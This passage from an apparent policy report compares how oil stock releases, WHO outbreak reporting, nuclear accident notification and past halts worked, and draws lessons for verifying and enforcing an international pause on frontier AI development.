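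The agency offered these as options for governments, businesses and households. It set no national shares for the demand cuts, though it had published a table of each country's contribution to the stock release, to the nearest 100,000 barrels. The Maritime Executive's *IMF warns against fuel hoarding* notes that European countries instead cut fuel taxes. Lower taxes make driving cheaper and so encourage people to use more of a scarce fuel.

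World demand fell anyway, by 5 million barrels a day from a year earlier in the second quarter and by 3.8 million in the third. Both drops were well above the rate at which members were releasing stocks. The IEA attributes the decline partly to missing supplies of refined fuel, high prices, electric vehicles and more efficient engines. People bought less because they could not get fuel or afford it, and consumption dropped in Sri Lanka and Thailand, among other countries. These cuts required no agreement, and they fell most heavily on those least able to pay.

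IEA members had tried a joint pledge before. The Iranian revolution disrupted oil exports in the winter of 1978–79, and in March 1979 the members promised to cut their oil demand by about 2 million barrels a day, roughly 5% of their consumption. Each government could choose its own measures and faced no penalty for missing the target. The agency also had a system for sharing oil among members in a severe shortage, but has never used it.

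The pledge largely failed. Companies and governments expected prices to rise, so they bought extra oil to fill their tanks, which pushed prices up further. In May the United States began subsidising imports of heating oil by $5 a barrel to secure enough for the winter. European governments were furious because their importers were bidding for the same cargoes. The price of crude more than doubled in about a year.

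Governments then turned to limits on oil imports. The G7 countries adopted them in June 1979 and IEA members in December, but many of the limits were too high to force much change. Recession and high prices eventually brought demand down.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) treats 1979 as a failure of cooperation and 1980 as a modest success. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies in late 1980, the IEA urged companies to draw on their stocks and avoid panic buying, and prices rose much less than in 1979. But stocks were unusually full and demand was already falling, so companies gave up little by following the advice. The two years together suggest that voluntary restraint can work when it requires little sacrifice, but is unlikely to when each party fears being the one left short.

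### Libya in 2011

The oil emergency of March 2026 was simple to act on because everyone could see it, but that was not true of the one in 2011. Civil war in Libya stopped most of the country's exports, about 1.5 million barrels a day, from late February. The IEA waited until 23 June to announce a release of 60 million barrels over 30 days, half of it from the United States.

By then many people doubted that there was an emergency. Saudi Arabia had said it would raise production. The secretary-general of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, said the market was not short of oil and called for the release to stop. Republicans accused President Obama of using an emergency reserve to bring down petrol prices. The IEA answered that demand would rise over the summer and the extra Saudi oil would take time to arrive. Oil prices dropped sharply on the day of the announcement but recovered within weeks,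 and in July the agency decided not to extend the release.

All 28 members at the time had still backed the decision. They could act on a disputed emergency because a mistake would do little harm. If OPEC was right, the members had sold some oil at a good price and could buy it back later. The dispute was also about a month's supply, and everyone could watch the market and reconsider when the month was over.

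An AI halt would be much harder to agree on with the same level of doubt. If the danger turned out to be small, developers would have given up months or years of progress and income they could not get back. That prospect would give people who doubted the danger good reason to resist, and anyone who merely wanted to continue would have good reason to claim the same doubts.

### Supplying and withholding

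A stock release supplies oil for a limited time. Governments know roughly how many barrels they will release, and the United States also knows when its barrels are due back. The IEA could also see the crisis easing in export and inventory figures.

A halt requires governments to hold back, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no date for resuming. That makes it more like the 1979 pledge to reduce oil demand than the 2026 stock release. It also resembles keeping exports open, since both require a government to give up an advantage it could take at once. IEA members were far less dependable at reducing demand and keeping exports open than at releasing stocks, even though they were allies and wanted the shortage to end. The United States and China would start a halt with much less trust in each other, and each would have more to gain if the other stopped alone.

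## Disease: outbreak alerts and the Ebola emergency of May 2026

Releasing oil lowers fuel prices for a government's own voters as well as for everyone else, while reporting an outbreak mainly helps other countries, which gain time to prepare, and the reporting country may lose trade and visitors. The International Health Regulations (IHR) therefore depend on countries acting against their own short-term interests. The country with the outbreak has to report it quickly, and the others have to resist shutting it out when WHO thinks a ban would do no good.

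### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

The procedure begins in the country where people fall ill. Officials there must assess a suspicious health event using four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

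If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* also requires states to report smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype in all circumstances. The fourth question makes the threat of foreign restrictions a reason to report, so a government is more likely to be required to report when doing so is likely to hurt it.

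The 24 hours start with the assessment, so if a country's doctors haven't recognised a disease, the virus can spread for months without the government missing a deadline.

Article 10 lets WHO share a report from unofficial sources with other states if the government concerned won't verify it and the risk is large enough to justify sharing it. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, calls the reform that introduced this power revolutionary because it limits state sovereignty.

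The Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread and may require a coordinated response. The country with the outbreak nominates at least one of the outside experts who advise on the decision.

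Amendments adopted in June 2024 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. The disease must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. WHO's recommendations remain non-binding even at this level.

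The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, and WHO lists the amended text as applying to 182 of the 196 parties. The United States rejected them in July 2025, citing national sovereignty, and Italy rejected them too. To opt out, a state only had to write to the Director-General before the deadline.

### Ebola in Congo and Uganda

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the northeastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (Congo). Four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola and found nothing, because the standard test does not detect Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, according to WHO (2026), and Congo declared an outbreak the same day. Uganda also confirmed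 a case that day, in a man who had come from Congo and died in hospital.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May but decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. By then Congo had reported 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A second traveller from Congo had fallen ill in Uganda, with no apparent link to the first, and 8 of the first 13 samples analysed in Kinshasa had tested positive. Both facts suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the reported numbers. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo virus. Tedros had consulted the governments of Congo and Uganda but not yet the expert committee, which met two days later and agreed with both decisions.

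The emergency declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation and 12 days after the first alert, which is fast for an international body. Far more time had been lost before the first alert, and estimates of how much kept growing. WHO first described a four-week gap between the earliest known patient's symptoms and confirmation, though the dates it gave were only about three weeks apart. Within days, WHO officials said the virus had circulated for "a couple months", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In August, genetic sequencing put the start three months before the declaration, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). That would be around mid-February.

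WHO attributes the delay to early symptoms that resemble malaria, laboratories that used the wrong test, and armed conflict that kept surveillance teams from travelling. None of these explanations involves concealment, and Tedros thanked both governments for their "frankness". Congo seems to have reported promptly once it had identified the disease, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved very little time. Better tests in the provincial laboratory might have saved much more.

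The alarm also did not stop the epidemic in Congo. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the virus was still spreading in 48 health zones, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Rising insecurity was the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. In the preceding three weeks, 452 of 720 reported deaths occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still not reaching care. Tedros kept the PHEIC in force on 18 November, and nine days later WHO updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

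Other countries fared much better. As of late August, Uganda had had no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and the experts praised its government for controlling the disease quickly. Kenya and Nigeria also had cases, but by mid-November both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. None of these countries faced an epidemic on Congo's scale, so the warning doesn't fully explain their success. But unlike Congo in April, they knew which virus to test for and which travellers to watch.

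### Who restricted travel

When Tedros declared the emergency, WHO advised every country to keep its borders open and not restrict travel or trade. It said such measures usually come from fear and have no basis in science. They push travellers towards unmonitored border crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak. WHO's formal recommendations, issued on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries.

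Several governments had already done otherwise. The table gives examples from a longer list in the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

| Country | Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May | Entry ban on non-citizens recently in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, extended to permanent residents on 22 May |
| Jordan | 19 May | Entry ban on travellers from Congo and Uganda |
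| Bahrain | 19 May | 30-day entry ban on foreign travellers from all three countries |
| The Bahamas | 26 May | 30-day entry ban on residents of all three countries |
| Canada | 27 May | 90-day entry ban on residents of all three countries |
| Thailand | 27 May | Quarantine of at least 21 days for arrivals from Congo and Uganda |

By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some form of travel restriction, according to Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). Kaseya complained that the bans would damage the economies of the countries they covered (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). The bans covered South Sudan, although it had not recorded a single case.

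African governments restricted travel too. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days, and Uganda limited travel from Congo while Ugandans faced bans elsewhere, according to Bernama (2026). Tedros visited the centre of the outbreak on 30 May and asked governments to reconsider the restrictions. In July the United States went further and announced restrictions affecting American citizens, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

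The bans also had effects that no government had ordered. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main international airport, because some countries would no longer admit people who had recently passed through it, including KLM's crews. A week earlier, Uganda had reported two confirmed cases, both linked to Congo.

Travel bans slow the international spread of disease a little. EPIcx lab estimated that major disruptions to travel delayed Ebola's spread to Europe by one to two weeks, and its spread within Africa by about a month at most. The delay is short because, as long as an epidemic keeps growing at its source, infected people will eventually travel abroad even if most flights stop. A health minister might still want those two weeks, and would also want voters to see the government doing something. Most of the burden would fall on people in Congo and Uganda, who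 can't vote in that minister's country.

This is a problem of restraint because each government can gain slightly from a travel ban, but if bans are the usual response to an honest report, all governments can expect slower reports in the next outbreak. Mohamed Janabi, WHO's director for Africa, said in June that flight restrictions and border closures discourage transparency (The Washington Times (2026)). Some governments did hold back, and the European Union's health security committee decided that even screening passengers on arrival was unnecessary.

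### Bans in 2009 and 2014

In each of two earlier emergencies, close to a quarter of all states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found 47 such states during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and 44 during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

For the 2014 epidemic, Worsnop used newspapers and government documents to record whether and when each of 194 states imposed a barrier. Guinea had reported its first cases in March, but WHO did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August. This long gap made it possible to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the outbreak. Of the 44 states that imposed barriers, only Gambia and Bahrain acted before the declaration. The rest acted on or after 9 August, and almost half of the 44 did so within two weeks of the declaration.

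With the number of Ebola cases held constant, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times. The association remained after Worsnop controlled for media coverage, and rich countries were no more likely than poor ones to act in that period. The evidence is fairly strong that WHO's declaration helped to provoke the bans WHO was advising against. It was probably not the only cause, since a second wave of barriers followed the first transmission of Ebola inside the United States in October.

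Worsnop's explanation fits the distinction between coordination and restraint. Some governments want to respond well but don't know how, and expert advice is enough for them. Others know the advice but face pressure at home to close the border, and will follow it only if ignoring it has consequences for them. WHO has had the power since 2005 to name governments that impose excessive measures, but did not use it in 2009 or 2014. It depends on those governments for money and cooperation.

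The other 150 states imposed no barriers in 2014, even though ignoring the advice carried no penalty. This is weak evidence that governments will hold back when doing so harms their interests, because many of these states probably had few travellers from West Africa and little to gain from a ban.

### Why a government might keep quiet

The SARS epidemic of 2002–03 is the standard case of late reporting. China told WHO of 300 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 12 weeks earlier. WHO's monitoring network had picked up signs of an outbreak in southern China by late November, but the Chinese government dismissed a request for more information, and WHO could not at that time warn other states without China's consent. WHO issued the first global alert on 12 March, after an infected doctor had carried the virus to Hong Kong.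 SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

Late reports can also have innocent causes, as Congo's did in 2026. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to examine whether delays came from poor laboratories and surveillance or from unwillingness to report. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness also caused delays, and concluded that better surveillance might not be enough unless governments also reduced the economic and political damage from reporting.

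Reporting can also bring rewards. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* used reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, during which the incentives to report changed twice. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported meningitis. After another large outbreak in 1996, an international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported, and some that had not reported before began to do so. Governments seem to have responded to both the penalty and the reward.

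But help does not always reach the country that raised the alarm. WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2022, and wealthy affected countries rolled out vaccines. Congo, where the disease had long circulated, had none available, according to a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response described in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026). A new variant spread there, and WHO declared a second emergency in 2024.

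### Publishing without consent

SARS led governments to finish a slow, decade-long revision of the regulations. The revised text, approved in 2005 and in force from 2007, gave WHO its power to publish information about an outbreak without the affected government's consent. Ge asks whether this made governments more forthcoming.

In Ge's model, a country with close political and economic ties to the rich powers reports anyway, because it can expect generous help and few bans. An isolated country expects the opposite and keeps quiet if it can. But once WHO can publish without its consent, the isolated country will probably face the bans either way, and may as well report. The reform makes silence less useful but does not reduce the harm a country suffers from reporting.

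Ge tested this with 2,874 outbreak reports that WHO published between 1996 and 2020, counted by year for 151 countries. Ge used each country's voting record at the United Nations to measure its political distance from the United States. After the reform, reports about distant countries increased relative to those about countries closer to the United States. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference, perhaps because bans and aid depend most on the United States and its allies.

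The measure is imperfect because more reports could mean more disease. The result held when Ge controlled for outbreaks recorded in a separate medical database, and when Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation. The size of the effect varied a lot with the statistical controls, and one of the eight main estimates was indistinguishable from zero. The result supports the view that the threat of publication gets some governments to report, but it doesn't establish how many.

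The reform did not stop governments from imposing travel bans on a country that reported a new threat, as South Africa found in 2021. Its scientists identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a suspension of flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day. The European Union, the United States and many others soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans had come too late to keep it out of Europe. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already causing most new infections there.

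Rwanda had a similar experience during its 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Africa CDC's *U.S. Travel Restrictions Related to the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* says that the agency opposed travel measures that penalised Rwanda for its openness, and that the United States lifted its travel notice after Rwanda showed strong control of the outbreak.

### The AI developer as the sender

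An AI company that reports a dangerous test result would be in much the same position as South Africa. Regulators, rivals and the public would get the warning, while the company might have to stop its own work. For example, a company that reported crossing one of the capability thresholds Amodei proposed might have to stop training.

An AI company would have more reason to keep quiet about a dangerous ability than a government would about an epidemic. Congo gained nothing from Ebola and badly needed outside help to end it, but the ability that alarms a regulator may be the one customers would pay for. A model unusually good at finding security flaws could help attackers, but it would also be very valuable to companies trying to fix those flaws.

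A 24-hour deadline like the one in the IHR would also leave a gap if it began when the company completed its assessment, because a company that never ran the relevant test would have nothing to report. Congo's laboratory used the wrong test by mistake, but a developer could choose a weak test on purpose, and an outsider might struggle to tell the difference.

The incentives would change if one company's report required every company to halt training. The company that reported would still lose income, but its rivals could not overtake it during the halt. A company that had fallen behind might welcome the halt, which would give it a reason to exaggerate its findings. Proposals for AI incident reporting therefore need to specify both who must report and who must stop after a report.

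If an AI authority had WHO's power to publish, that alone would not make companies report. In Ge's model, WHO can detect an outbreak on its own, which is often realistic because sick people go to hospitals and journalists write about clusters of deaths. But an internal test of an unreleased AI model may leave no trace outside the company, so an authority could threaten to publish the result only if inspectors or employees had told it about the result.

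## Nuclear accidents: notification after Chernobyl

If a government hides a large nuclear accident, its neighbours will probably notice within days, because the wind carries radioactive dust to their instruments. Such an accident is much easier to detect from abroad than an unreleased AI model's test results. But the government may still refuse to admit the accident after other countries detect it, as happened when a radioactive cloud spread over Europe in 2017.

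### From the explosion to the announcement

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The table gives the main events in Moscow time, which was two hours ahead of Swedish time.

| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | The reactor explodes |
| 27 April, 14:00 | Soviet authorities begin evacuating Pripyat, the plant's town |
| 28 April, 09:00 | A check at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant finds radioactivity on an engineer's shoes |
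| 28 April, 12:00 | Sweden's radiation protection institute learns of the readings |
| 28 April, 15:00 | Swedish defence scientists report a reactor accident, probably in the Soviet Union |
| 28 April, about 21:00 | The Soviet Union announces the accident |

The announcement came almost 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. By then, the Soviet authorities had evacuated a town of about 49,000 people, so they knew the accident was serious.

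Managers at Forsmark first assumed that one of their own reactors was leaking. They sent about 700 people away from the site and prepared to shut down a reactor at two hours' notice, with oil-fired power stations ready to replace its electricity, according to a log published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. They cancelled these preparations that afternoon, as evidence grew that the fallout had come from elsewhere.

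The defence scientists had a network of air filters that Sweden had built to check whether other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. The mixture of radioactive substances on a Stockholm filter showed that the release came from a reactor. Scientists used weather records to trace the air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) lists five Soviet sites that fitted this path, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden. Within hours of the first alarm, Swedish scientists had worked out what kind of accident it was and roughly where it had happened, but they didn't yet know which plant was responsible or how much more radiation was coming.

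After two days of silence, the official Soviet news agency Tass reported little more than that an accident had damaged a reactor and that people were receiving help. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented. A second statement the next day described a "disaster" with two dead and thousands evacuated. Outsiders had little reason to trust the official death toll after the initial silence, and the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster* also carried an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000 deaths. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within three months, and later deaths from cancer may number in the thousands.

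The delay probably did limited harm in Sweden. Swedish authorities never thought it necessary to hand out iodine tablets or tell people to stay indoors, and their main precaution was to keep dairy cows off contaminated grass. Countries closer to the plant had more use for an early warning. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April and eventually treated more than ten million of them. A dose of iodine stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but it works best if people take it before exposure or within a few hours after.

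The Soviet Union would also have lost trade if it had reported the accident promptly. In May 1986 the European Community suspended imports of many fresh foods from the Soviet Union and six other countries in eastern Europe. Those six had not had an accident, much as South Sudan had no Ebola cases when other governments banned its travellers in 2026. The Soviet Union would probably have faced the food ban whether or not it had reported the accident first, because importing countries could measure the fallout themselves.

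### A treaty in five months

On 5 May, nine days after the explosion, G7 leaders called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, backed the idea in a television address on 14 May. Government experts met in Vienna in late July and had a draft by mid-August, helped by guidelines on reporting that the IAEA had published the year before. The agency's members adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September.

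The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia consented at once. The Soviet Union ratified it in December 1986, and the United States in September 1988.

Negotiators could move this fast partly because the treaty requires little of states. A state needs an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and must use it after an accident. It doesn't have to change how it designs or runs its reactors.

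Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers reactors "wherever located", which takes in those on ships and submarines. It also covers fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and nuclear power sources in spacecraft. An accident at one of these has to meet three conditions before the duty to notify applies:

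- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed a border or may cross one.
- The release could matter for radiation safety in another state.

The treaty sets no numerical threshold for the third condition, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it must report.

After the first warning, Article 5 requires the state to share what it knows about the cause and likely course of the accident, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps taken. The Swedes could not have measured most of this from Stockholm. However, the convention only requires a government to warn other states and the IAEA, not its own citizens, who were the people in greatest danger in 1986. By 2005 doctors had recorded about 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children, and attributed a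 large fraction of them to the accident.

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" choose to report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) all promised to do so. According to the Dutch government's record of the treaty, India complained of "serious and inherent defects" but ratified it anyway, citing the five promises. The record also shows that Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, including those whose effects stayed inside one country.

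The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident and gives nobody a right to inspect a suspected site. A state that believes another has broken the rules can ask for talks and, after a year, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both arbitration and the court when it joins, as the United States, Russia, China, France and India did.

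The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* has 136 parties, including every UN member with a working nuclear power plant. The latest, Kyrgyzstan, joined in October 2025. North Korea signed the convention in 1986 but never ratified it, although it said it would apply it provisionally.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors and does not occur in nature. Half of it decays in about a year, so too little was left from Chernobyl to affect the readings.

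The amounts measured were tiny. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* gives a range from 0.8 millionths to 145 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so the lowest reading meant about one decay a fortnight in each cubic metre. These levels did not threaten anyone's health in the countries that measured them. The release may have been dangerous close to its source, and French experts estimated that one of this size would justify protecting people within several kilometres.

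The IAEA asked 43 states in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the readings, and none reported one. On 21 November Russia's weather service confirmed high ruthenium levels at two stations within 100 kilometres of Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses used reactor fuel. The next day Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, said the ruthenium "did not come from a Rosatom facility" and denied any incident at its sites.

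Scientists looked for the source of the ruthenium without Russia's cooperation. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, assembled about 1,100 air measurements and 200 of rain and fallout. They ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania, where concentrations had been high, and concluded that the ruthenium came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak.

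Locating such a source works like the Swedish analysis of 1986, but with far more data. Researchers use a computer model and weather records to estimate how much ruthenium each station would have recorded from a release at a given place and time. They then look for the place, time and quantity that best fit the actual readings. With Mayak as the source, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) estimates a release of about 250 trillion becquerels of ruthenium-106, an amount that weighs about two grams. The simulated concentrations were within a factor of five of the observed ones for 72% of the measurements.

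Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, provided separate evidence by comparing a filter that had collected air in Vienna during the episode with four filters from before and after. Ruthenium has several stable forms, and their proportions depend on the fuel that produced them. The four other filters matched natural ruthenium. The filter from the episode matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one common kind of VVER. Fuel used to make plutonium for weapons would have left different proportions. Only one filter came from the episode, but its difference from natural ruthenium was far too large for natural processes to explain.

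The ruthenium-106 may have escaped while Mayak was processing fuel for an intensely radioactive source, which it had agreed to make for a physics experiment in Italy. Meeting the specification would have required fuel that had cooled for two years or less instead of the usual three. Fresher fuel contains more ruthenium-106, which can escape as a gas during processing.

Rosatom rejected all of this. In 2019 it argued that such a large release would have set off alarms at the plant and left traces in its workers, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Rosatom said an independent laboratory had checked 250 workers and found nothing. It also said that neither the Russian regulator nor an international inquiry had found signs of an accident. A Russian institute had set up that inquiry, which concluded in April 2018 that it could not determine the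 release's origin from the data.

The case for Mayak is still strong. The wind models and the fuel analysis are largely independent of each other, and most of the models trace the release to an area where Mayak is the only nuclear facility. Rosatom's evidence is harder to weigh because outsiders depended on Russia for access to the site. But nobody outside Russia has published plant records that would prove what happened at Mayak. As of August 2025, no country had declared the release (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*).

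The convention did little to change this. It gave states a ready channel for warnings, but no state used it. The IAEA could ask questions and collect data, but it could not send inspectors to Mayak or require a satisfactory answer. Russia had opted out of arbitration and the court, so no neighbour could force a ruling.

If Mayak was the source, it is unclear whether Russia's silence broke the treaty. Russia could argue that the release was too weak to harm people abroad and so failed the third condition in Article 1. A critic could reply that the words "could" and "may" in that article require a warning before anyone knows whether the cloud is harmless. The broader duty that Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted would have closed this gap in the treaty's text.

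The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident within hours of its detection in Sweden, though no treaty required it to, while Russia admitted nothing in 2017 despite belonging to the convention. The difference in scale probably explains most of this contrast. In 1986 the reactor was still burning and Soviet officials were asking Swedish and West German experts how to put it out, so denial was impractical. In 2017 the cloud faded by itself, and silence apparently had no serious consequences for Russia.

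### What it took to close Chernobyl

While the convention was being negotiated, Soviet engineers were preparing to restart the plant's other reactors. Reactor 1 restarted at the start of October 1986, within a week of the convention's adoption. Reactor 2 followed in November, and reactor 3, which shared a building with the destroyed reactor, in December 1987. The Soviet Union wanted the electricity, and no agreement it had signed prohibited the restarts.

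Ukraine's parliament voted in 1990 to close the plant within five years, but reversed the decision in October 1993. By then Ukraine was independent, very short of energy and in debt to Russia for fuel. A fire had permanently shut down reactor 2 in 1991, leaving two reactors running. They produced about 5% of Ukraine's electricity, and Western governments considered their design unsafe.

Those governments therefore offered money. On 20 December 1995, Ukraine signed a memorandum with the G7 and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000. In return it was to get about $2.3 billion, only about $500 million of it in grants. The other $1.8 billion was loans, largely for projects that would earn or save enough to repay them. The most important of these was completing two half-built reactors at other sites, Khmelnytskyi and Rivne, to replace the lost power.

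Reactor 1 closed in November 1996. President Leonid Kuchma ordered the last reactor shut on 15 December 2000, more than 14 years after the accident.

Ukraine received less help with replacement power than it expected. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) approved a $215 million loan for the two new reactors a week before the closure, and the European Commission approved another $585 million. Ukraine objected to the conditions, which included higher electricity prices, and the deal collapsed in late 2001. Ukraine finished both reactors in 2004, mostly with its own money. The EBRD and the Commission then lent about $125 million for safety improvements, less than a sixth of the $800 million they had approved in 2000.

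Donors were more generous with the clean-up. They eventually spent about €2 billion on securing the destroyed reactor, including a steel arch that engineers slid over it in 2016, and also paid for facilities to handle the plant's fuel and waste. This benefited Ukraine greatly, but it also protected the donors from further fallout and did not replace the plant's electricity.

Ukraine thus closed Chernobyl's last reactor, and gave up its main leverage, before the largest loans had arrived. It might have closed the plant eventually without a deal, since the old reactors needed expensive work. But nuclear power's worst accident had not been enough to close the plant. Closing it also took a change of government, five years of notice after the memorandum, and a promise of money that the other side only partly kept.

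The sum was also small compared with what an AI halt would put at stake. Adjusted for inflation, $2.3 billion in 1995 is very roughly $5 billion today, less than the cost of the chips for two of the 100,000-chip clusters described earlier. Ukraine was giving up ageing reactors that produced a small share of its power, and the countries paying it did not compete with it in electricity generation.

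### Does a training run leave a cloud?

Under the convention, a state must report an accident that has already happened or is under way. By then, if its neighbours can measure the fallout, the state has little to gain by keeping quiet, and reporting can bring help. An AI company ordered to halt would have to stop before any accident, while its work was still going well and its rivals might be continuing.

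A training run has no equivalent of fallout. Two grams of ruthenium were enough for scientists to identify the type of reactor that had produced it, using a filter in Vienna, more than 2,000 kilometres from Mayak. Outsiders may be able to observe the heat and heavy electricity use of a large training run, but a data centre serving customers produces the same signs, and its heat carries no comparable information about what the chips are calculating.

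Some effects of AI do cross borders on their own. If a model broke into computers in another country, the victims might find traces of the attack and work out where it came from, much as the Swedes did with their filters. A notification treaty could help then, because the developer would know things about the model that the victims could not learn quickly. But the warning would come after the developer had trained the model, which a halt is meant to prevent.

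## Two halts that demanded restraint: nuclear tests in 1958 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, even though they were in an arms race and their scientists disagreed about how much harm the tests did. In March 2019 aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within a few days, before anyone had established why two of the planes had crashed. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. Halts can therefore happen even when they require sacrifice and the danger is disputed, but only the nuclear powers stopped by choice.

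### The dispute over fallout

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health. But Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that the AEC's own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food.

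The argument over fallout was hard to settle because any victims would be scattered among the many people who get cancer anyway. A study by American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, but it came out in 2001, decades after governments had to decide in 1958 whether to halt testing.

President Dwight Eisenhower had other reasons to stop testing. He worried about his country's reputation, and complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His advisers also told him that a halt might benefit the United States. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe estimated that American weapons would be ahead of Soviet ones in nearly every weight class by the end of the year, and a ban would help preserve that lead. The AEC and the Defense Department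 still wanted to test.

### Three promises and no treaty

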